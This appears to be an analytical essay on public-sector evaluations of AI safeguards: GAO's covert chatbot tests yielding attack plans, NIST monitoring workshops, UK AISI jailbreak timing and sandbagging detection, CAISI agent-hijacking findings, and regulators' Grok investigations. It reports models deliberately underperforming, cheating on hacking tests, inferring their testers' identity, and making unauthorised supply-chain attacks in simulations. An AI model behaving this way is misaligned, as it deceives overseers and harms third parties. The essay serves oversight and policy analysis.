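Most of the published figures on how well safeguards work come from the companies that built them. GAO, which does not sell AI products, has published three main reports on the subject. The first, from October 2024, is a survey of company practices, for which GAO asked developers about their safeguards. A short briefing on misuse followed in December 2025, and in November 2026 GAO released the results of its covert tests of four chatbots.

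### What developers told GAO in 2024

Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey requested the 2024 report, which GAO prepared between June and October of that year. GAO interviewed representatives of eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It also read the companies' technical documents and outside research on attacks and training data. All eight companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of their AI. The study left out developers that had made no such commitments, and those developers may take fewer precautions.

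The companies said they test models on benchmarks, have specialist teams assess them before release, attack them through red teaming, write privacy and safety policies, and monitor how people use the released models. GAO reported that benchmark results can be hard to interpret because the industry lacks evaluation standards, and that a model may score well on questions that appeared in its training data. One expert told GAO that a developer may not have specialist teams assess all of its models. Experts also said that red teaming does not always find a weakness or lead to a fix.

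The developers acknowledged in their own documents that, despite continual monitoring, their models could still give false or biased answers and attackers could get past the safeguards. These admissions are believable because a company has little to gain by making them, but they are vague. Saying that attackers could get past the safeguards is true whether a model fails to block one attack in ten or one in a million. GAO added that when developers release a new model, they may focus on its improvements rather than advertise such limits.

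GAO did not test whether any of the practices worked. It reported one developer's example of progress, a prompt injection that had worked on an earlier version of a model but that the current version recognised as forbidden. This shows that the developer fixed one weakness, but the developer chose the example. GAO usually attributed practices to "one developer" or "some developers" without naming them, so a hospital could not use the report to compare suppliers.

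GAO also asked how the companies select and clean their training data, but they gave only general descriptions, such as saying it came from the public internet, and treated the rest as proprietary. GAO wrote that without the details it could not evaluate how well the companies' processes kept the data in line with their own privacy and safety policies. One expert said companies had become less open about training data over time.

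This secrecy makes it harder to judge the risk of data poisoning, because outsiders who can't see a developer's filters can't estimate how many planted documents would get past them. Graf and colleagues, for example, based their estimate on a public set of filters. But publishing developers' filters would help attackers write text that passes them, so a confidential audit might be better than full disclosure.

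### What federal agencies told GAO in 2025

Government departments are customers of these developers and sometimes deploy generative AI themselves. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) draws on the views of officials at 12 agencies and lists of AI projects from 11 of them. The number of generative AI projects listed rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The lists contained duplicates and gaps, but GAO considered them good enough for a general overview.

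Officials at five of the 12 agencies (the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State, and NASA) told GAO that generative AI can produce biased or false outputs. GAO counted the agencies that raised the problem and did not measure how often it occurred, so the other seven may have it too. Defense and Energy officials also said that generative AI systems face cybersecurity threats and need more work to reduce their weaknesses.

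According to Defense and NASA officials, some users don't understand how a system produces its results and can be too certain that they are right. These users are unlikely to report false answers because they don't notice them.

All 12 agencies restrict the use of generative AI in some way. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, for example, let staff use commercial tools only with public information. Such rules protect confidential data but don't help staff spot false answers.

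### The December 2025 briefing

GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) is a short briefing for policymakers that draws on NIST's taxonomy of attacks and GAO's earlier work. Its main finding, that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, is well supported. NIST and others had already found that nobody can fully secure an AI system, and GAO cited researchers who said they had got past a new system's safeguards a day after its release. But the briefing gives no failure rates, so its finding doesn't distinguish a system that fails every day from one that fails once a year.

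GAO also wrote that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources, because attackers and researchers keep finding new ways around them. Developers themselves report that they have to train a new probe for each model, and that training an automated attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red takes a lot of computing power. A small developer may be unable to afford this work, and if a developer stops paying for it, its existing safeguards will probably become less effective.

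GAO's claim that developers' incentives focus primarily on improving performance, not on security problems such as misuse, is harder to assess. GAO gave no figures for what developers spend on either, and other evidence is mixed. Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention rule under pressure from business customers, which fits GAO's view. But it also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which made the model less useful to many paying customers. Developers also have a commercial reason to prevent some attacks, since companies will hesitate to buy an agent that leaks their files. That incentive is weaker when the victim isn't a customer.

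### How GAO ran the covert tests

In the same month, GAO began the audit that included its covert tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and harm the economy.

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes one test each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. GAO chose these platforms because usage statistics showed they were the four most used in April 2026. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios: an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

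GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, so the investigators could not give a product the scenario they expected it to handle worst. It labelled the platforms A to D without revealing which was which, and it withheld its prompts and the technical details of the plans.

In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They used individual accounts, starting with free ones and later paying for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. They planned to end a test as soon as the platform gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

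The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. The investigators then got past the safeguards with other techniques, which GAO described as common.

The most encouraging result of the tests is that the prewritten prompts failed, which suggests that developers had prepared for known attacks. Like the prompt injection defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the safeguards stopped fixed attacks but not attackers who adapted. All four products would have passed if GAO had used only the prewritten prompts.

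GAO's staff checked the information by doing research, visiting locations and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. The staff did not build a device or attack anything. They could not verify every step, partly for safety and partly for lack of time. GAO counted information as viable if someone could probably act on a plan based on it, even if the attack might fail for reasons outside the plan, such as bad weather or the arrival of the police.

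### What the safeguards did

GAO got information it judged viable from each of the four platforms in less than 12 hours. All four suggested targets and methods, and three suggested timing. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the 12-hour figure applies to its investigators, not to attackers in general. Hassan left out that caution when she said that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours, as reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

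On every platform, the safeguards reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them. After testing, one company suspended the covert account, according to Brinsa. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, though GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

The review that leads to a late suspension may still prevent an attack, even though the user has already read the model's responses. A real attacker would need time to prepare, during which the company could examine the account and call the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. GAO could not test how often a later review would stop an attacker, because its investigators were not preparing an attack.

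On site visits, GAO found some mistakes in the plans, including one platform's plan that put roads in the wrong place and another's that left out an obstacle, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. These mistakes would make an attack harder, but an attacker could also find them by visiting the site.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said experts had confirmed that both kinds of attack would have had an effect. GAO concluded that malicious people who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm" to the country. The experts' opinions support the possibility of such harm but don't show that it was likely, since GAO left some steps unchecked and real attackers make mistakes and get caught.

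### How the companies replied

GAO's report includes comments from all four companies, which generally pointed to their existing policies and noted that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every harmful use. All four said their products had improved since the tests. Google added that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each new model.

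Anthropic accepted that someone who tries hard enough can make an AI system produce harmful content, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked. Both statements could be true if Anthropic received the findings but not the full conversations. GAO is right not to publish the conversations, but it should give them to developers in confidence, because developers need them to work out which safeguard failed and fix it.

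Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. Each platform had only one test, in one scenario, so any difference between two platforms could be due to the scenario or to chance. GAO did not publish a ranking, and its main finding is the same for all four products, so this objection is less serious than it would be for a ranking.

In its comments, Anthropic said that it assumes attackers can defeat any single protection and therefore uses several layers. That is sensible, but GAO tested finished products with whatever layers the companies had in place at the time, and its investigators still obtained the information on each platform.

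OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and counted three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policies, according to Brinsa. Walsh said that one company, which he did not name, had similarly classified more than 300 prompts. By its count, about a third had received harmless answers and another third refusals, and in the rest the model had steered the conversation towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop. He replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

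The companies' counts and GAO's finding can both be right, because a low failure rate per response can mean a high failure rate per conversation. If each response has an independent 1% chance of falling short, the chance of at least one such response in 325 is

1 − 0.99^325 ≈ 0.96

or 96%. A user can also assemble a plan from answers that break no rule individually, as with the ransom job split into small programming questions. GAO's measure is therefore the better guide to what a patient attacker can get. Counting individual responses is still useful to a developer, because it identifies the answers that need fixing.

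Walsh argued that current technology cannot determine why someone is asking a question. This is a problem for classifiers when a thief and a security tester ask the same thing. But this problem does not fully explain GAO's results. The safeguards on all four platforms had already reacted to something in the conversations, so at least part of the failure was that the platforms still provided the information after those warnings.

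GAO accepted that the companies would keep refining their safeguards, but it did not think their assurances answered its findings. It concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk. The tests are good evidence of danger, but they all took place in one spring, so they cannot show whether the risk is growing. That conclusion needs other evidence, such as the spread of AI and the models' increasing abilities.

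### What four tests can show

By succeeding at least once on each platform, GAO showed that people without special access could get past the safeguards of all four products in spring 2026. These results are not enough to estimate how often similar attempts would succeed.

Suppose that many teams with the same skills and time limit had tried, and that a share p of them would have succeeded on any given platform. The chance of four successes in four tests is p^4. The lowest value of p that keeps this chance at 5% or more comes from

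p^4 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.47

The results are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 50% to 100%. The uncertainty is much greater for a single platform, since by the same standard one success in one test rules out only success rates below 5%.

Even these limits apply only to teams like GAO's working on similar scenarios. GAO did not choose the scenarios at random from everything a criminal might want, and its investigators may have been more patient or skilful than a typical attacker. The tests also can't be used to estimate what share of all harmful requests gets through, because nobody knows how many people try or how soon they give up.

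GAO checked only whether safeguards failed to block harmful help. A developer could have passed all four tests by making its chatbot refuse to discuss explosives or electricity at all, but that would have made it useless to mining engineers and electricians. Sending each platform harmless questions on the same subjects would have shown how much room the developer had to tighten its safeguards.

The tests also leave uncertain how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could find without them. According to GAO, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That could matter a great deal, since some would-be attackers presumably give up during weeks of research. But the four tests timed only people who used chatbots. To measure the time saved, GAO would also have needed people to plan the same attacks with an ordinary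 search engine.

An attacker also needs more than information. According to ABC News, Anthropic reported in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. ABC News also noted that gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings, according to the authorities. The most important kind of help probably depends on the crime, since planning a shooting takes much less technical knowledge than building a missile.

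Because GAO chose the most popular platforms, it did not test open-weight models. Even if all four companies had blocked the investigators completely, a determined attacker could have tried an open-weight model instead. Strong safeguards on the popular platforms would still stop people who don't know about open-weight models or can't run them.

The tests also don't cover the newest models. Since the spring, Anthropic has released the Fable models and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, both with new safeguards. SecureBio's tests of Astra suggest that OpenAI has improved, as it claims, at least in biology, although Astra still answered some harmful requests. None of this shows how the new products would respond to GAO's investigators, and Brinsa notes that promises are no substitute for repeating the tests.

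Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, Mascaro reported. She could ask GAO to repeat the tests on current models. If improvements had cut the success rate to 20%, the chance of four successes in four new tests would be 0.2^4, or about one in 600. Four more successes would therefore be strong evidence that the rate was still well above 20%.

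Measuring a platform's failure rate to within ten percentage points would take up to about 100 tests. At 12 hours each, 100 tests would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months for one full-time investigator. That is a modest amount of work for a government auditor, but the result would become outdated whenever the developer changed its model or safeguards.

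## What other government tests and reviews found

GAO tested four chatbots using ordinary accounts and no help from the companies. Other public bodies have questioned the people who monitor AI models, tested safeguards with the developers' cooperation, and opened legal investigations. Their work helps explain why some products resist attack far better than others.

### What practitioners told NIST

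In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues studied what stops organisations from monitoring deployed AI well. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks from the study's April and May 2025 workshops by subject, and the team sorted passages from published papers in the same way. The table lists the six resulting categories of monitoring, with one difficulty from each.

| Category | Question | One difficulty |
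|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Monitors often have no reliable correct answers to compare outputs with |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs sit in many separate systems |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | Surveys may attract only unhappy users |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave deceptively |
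| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Organisations do little to track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people to flourish? | Incident reports can miss a harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other obstacles affect every category. A hospital or bank that wants to monitor a chatbot has no trusted standard for what to measure. Such standards are hard to write partly because a measure that suits a homework helper may be useless for a system that summarises medical notes. Participants also didn't know whether anyone had assessed the tools on sale. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, so nobody can simply add up their counts.

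Monitoring teams also lack information, partly because privacy law and customers' contracts can stop companies from pooling their records. Employees sometimes ask a chatbot work questions through a personal account, which their employer can't see. Access to training data can also matter. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the data failed.

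Rapid change makes these problems worse. A supplier may add a feature before its customers have worked out how to monitor it, and a standard written this year may not suit next year's models. Human reviewers struggle to keep up when a system gains users quickly. NIST's *New Report*, a summary released with the study, lists basic questions that remain open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.

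### Competition, cost and staffing

Some workshop participants doubted that customers would pay extra for monitoring. Others said that developers and deployers have little incentive to worry about harm to people or to report incidents. A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and bad press, while its competitors learn from the mistake without taking those risks. Participants also described a habit of working quickly and tolerating failures, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

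A company that pays for monitoring can still measure the wrong thing. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once it becomes a target. For example, if a review team's bonus depends on how many flags it closes, the team can earn more by reading each one less carefully. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to find. Counting blocked prompts is easy, so a company may report that number and neglect the harmful prompts it didn't block.

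Monitoring an agent through a long task is particularly expensive. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a model that is slightly weaker or costs more to run, so that its behaviour stays easy to monitor. Automated checks such as Anthropic's newest classifiers can be cheap, but human reviewers are expensive. Qualified people are also hard to hire, and an organisation without them may not notice what it is missing. NIST itself had trouble keeping staff, and four of the study's eight authors had left by the time it was published.

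These findings all rest on what practitioners told Rao and colleagues, who took no measurements of their own. One participant said that many organisations don't check whether customers have adapted their models to produce child sexual abuse material, but this could describe a few companies or most of the industry. The participants also chose to attend workshops on monitoring, so they probably care about it more than most people in their field. Still, the workshops raised problems that the papers had neglected. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have paid too little attention to how people interact with AI systems.

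### Models that behave differently under observation

The one barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically under security is deceptive behaviour, such as a model behaving well only while someone is watching.

The UK AI Security Institute has looked for a related behaviour called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In its December 2025 trends report, it wrote that models could sandbag when testers told them to, but that it had not caught any doing so unprompted. When it tried to detect this induced sandbagging in small models, probes of the model's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the model's text did worse as tasks got harder. Both methods did worse on a larger model that used tools to complete a complicated task. One likely reason is that a deliberate failure on a hard task looks much like a genuine one.

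In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had run an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An agent that can work out who is testing it has much of the information it would need to behave well to pass a test and then misbehave in ordinary use, though neither result shows that a model has done this.

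### How long UK AISI took to break safeguards

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Since experts could break every system tested, the time they took was a more useful measurement than whether they succeeded.

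The institute found a 40-fold difference between two leading systems in the effort needed to jailbreak them for requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

Each figure appears to come from a single search, so luck may have played a part. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and the expert was equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that the second search would take at least k times as long as the first is then

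1 / (1 + k)

which is about 2.4% for k = 40. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, though two searches can't establish that it was 40 times harder.

Seven hours is still only a day's work for one expert. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else has published if it still works, so how quickly developers fix known jailbreaks also matters.

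Protection varied widely between companies. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Protection also varied by topic. Biology was among the best defended, and jailbreaks for other topics were often much easier to find. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Developers may find it easier to block a topic that has few harmless uses, and some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect.

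UK AISI attributed these differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building, testing and deploying their defences, and to which products they chose to protect. To check whether more capable models were harder to attack, it compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how often they withstood attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

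This is good evidence that safeguards won't improve by themselves as models become more capable. It is weaker evidence that effort is the explanation, because the institute published no comparable measure of effort. But its staff had worked with several companies' safeguards and were in a good position to judge. If they are right, a developer can get much better protection by putting more effort into it, and the competitive pressure that NIST's participants described is one reason some don't.

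### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak become a less useful measure of security, because the attackers' main expenses are then computing power and access to the model. But an automated search may send enough suspicious requests for account-level review to detect it.

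In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reported how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. This was not a government test, but it suggests that the differences between companies persisted into 2026. Given UK AISI's record, it would be unwise to assume that the latter two models are unbreakable.

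A safeguard that eventually fails can still be worth having if it delays misuse. UK AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. For hacking, the buffer seems to be getting shorter. Around July 2026, the institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A bank that relies on closed models' safeguards to keep criminals from gaining a new hacking ability may therefore have less than half a year to fix its own systems.

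Developers of open-weight models can try to lengthen the delay by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October, UK AISI reported that this worked for models that deal with proteins and did not remove too much else, but that further training could undo it.

### Testing with the developers' help

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have learned much of what they know through access that GAO didn't have. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with the two bodies, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic let government researchers test Claude at different stages of development and use its classifiers.

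CAISI's work with OpenAI uncovered two new flaws that affected the company's AI agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking agents and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

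At Anthropic, the government researchers found several prompt injection attacks and a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's usual detection. The jailbreak was so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. OpenAI worked with UK AISI from May to August 2025 to test and improve the protections in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse.

These examples are the best evidence that government testing makes products safer. GAO could tell developers that their chatbots had produced viable attack plans, but testers who can see the classifiers can also find out which part failed. However, the accounts come from the companies, which are more likely to announce flaws they have fixed than ones they haven't, so the examples don't show how many of the testers' findings led to changes.

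Access also lets testers study a model with its protections turned off. Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, UK AISI ran the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's cyber classifiers disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks, including attacks on software that other people would install, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The result does not measure how often customers would see such behaviour, because the released product has classifiers meant to block it.

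UK AISI had a practical reason to simulate everything. In August it had disclosed that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. Government testers face some of the same monitoring problems as the companies they test, and a failure can delay their work for weeks.

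### CAISI's agreements and its independence

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements. The evaluations cover cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks, but officials don't block releases. If CAISI finds a serious weakness, it has to persuade the developer to act.

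CAISI also tests foreign models. In a joint evaluation published in July, CAISI and UK AISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in hacking ability. This result helps to estimate how much damage someone could do with the model, but it doesn't measure how readily the model refuses a criminal's request or how well it resists planted instructions. A business considering the model would want to know those things too.

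By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Publishing such reports is one of the few ways a body without legal powers can pressure a company. CAISI's November draft on evaluation methods does not replace results on particular models.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since filled in as acting director. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross,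 the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might change or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither article gives evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But when the centre publishes little, outsiders have no good way to check its findings, and even an honest favourable result will carry less weight. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would check compliance.

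### The investigations of Grok

Regulators can demand documents from an unwilling company. The most prominent cases so far concern Grok, which is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that put the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more.

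Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

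Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, the developer, and in January urgently asked it to clarify how it was protecting British users. But on 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. The Act covers a service if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornography. Many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The Act therefore applies more readily to a harmful image that a chatbot posts to a social network than to the same image in a private chat.

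In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Like GAO's covert tests, this let them see what the product did for a user instead of relying on the company's description. Ofcom also used its legal powers to collect a large amount of information from X.

Ofcom also found a problem that had little to do with the original complaint. Under certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems, and in October Ofcom set aside that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had reached no conclusion on the main question by its last update, on 14 October. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must publish provisional findings and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

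The problem may have persisted. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when prompted, even when the user said the subject had not consented. Ofcom has not yet ruled on Reuters' finding.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X should have included it. X may dispute that reading of the law, but the omission shows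 a weakness in letting companies decide what to assess, since they can leave out the riskiest part.

Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, an example of the staffing problem that NIST's participants described in general terms. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or about 28 million for each member of a three-person team. Most blocking of misuse is automated, so this ratio alone doesn't prove neglect. But two or three people could hardly have built several layers of defence, tested them, investigated flagged accounts and dealt with new attacks.

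Privacy regulators can also investigate chatbots, because data protection law applies to personal information whether or not a chatbot counts as a social network. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which is difficult for a model that sometimes invents facts about real people. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, and regulators abroad opened parallel investigations of Grok, but none has published results. Canadian privacy regulators have published results from their investigation of OpenAI, which covered the use of personal information in training, something customers can't see from the chat window.

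### What each method can reveal

| Method | Examples | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and company documents | GAO's 2024 report | Which precautions companies say they take | Whether those precautions work |
| Workshops | NIST's 2025 workshops | Obstacles that practitioners have noticed | How common or serious each obstacle is |
| Covert tests | GAO's 2026 tests, Ofcom's audit | What a user can get from the finished product | Which safeguard failed, and why |
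| Tests with company cooperation | UK AISI, CAISI | Flaws inside the system and how to fix them | How much misuse gets through in everyday use |
| Legal investigation | Ofcom, European Commission | Internal records that a company would prefer to keep private | Anything quickly, or anything about services outside the law |

Testers who depend on a company's cooperation usually have to make concessions to get it. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems in its 10-minute and seven-hour comparison, and describes its report as a study of trends, not a comparison of developers. This may help keep companies willing to share unreleased safeguards, but it also means a hospital choosing between suppliers can't find out which one had the weak safeguards. FAR.AI named the models it tested, but outsiders are less likely to find the kind of flaw that CAISI found in OpenAI's agent.

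Voluntary testing also tends to start with the companies most confident in their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing their models with government testers well before xAI agreed to, and theirs were the models that withstood FAR.AI's test. Results from willing companies may therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

Legal powers solve that problem, but using them takes time. Ofcom and the Commission had each spent more than ten months on Grok without a final decision, while developers released several generations of models. Regulators can still use a ruling to punish past conduct and set a rule for other companies, but its findings about the product will be out of date by the time they issue it.

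Cooperative tests, covert tests and workshops do not measure how often ordinary users misuse a model, because none of the participants are ordinary users. Only the companies' own records could show this, and even those would omit any misuse the classifiers missed. A regulator could get a better estimate by requiring a company to provide a random sample of conversations, with names removed, for the regulator's staff to check. For rare kinds of misuse, however, the staff would have to read thousands of private conversations to find a few dangerous ones.
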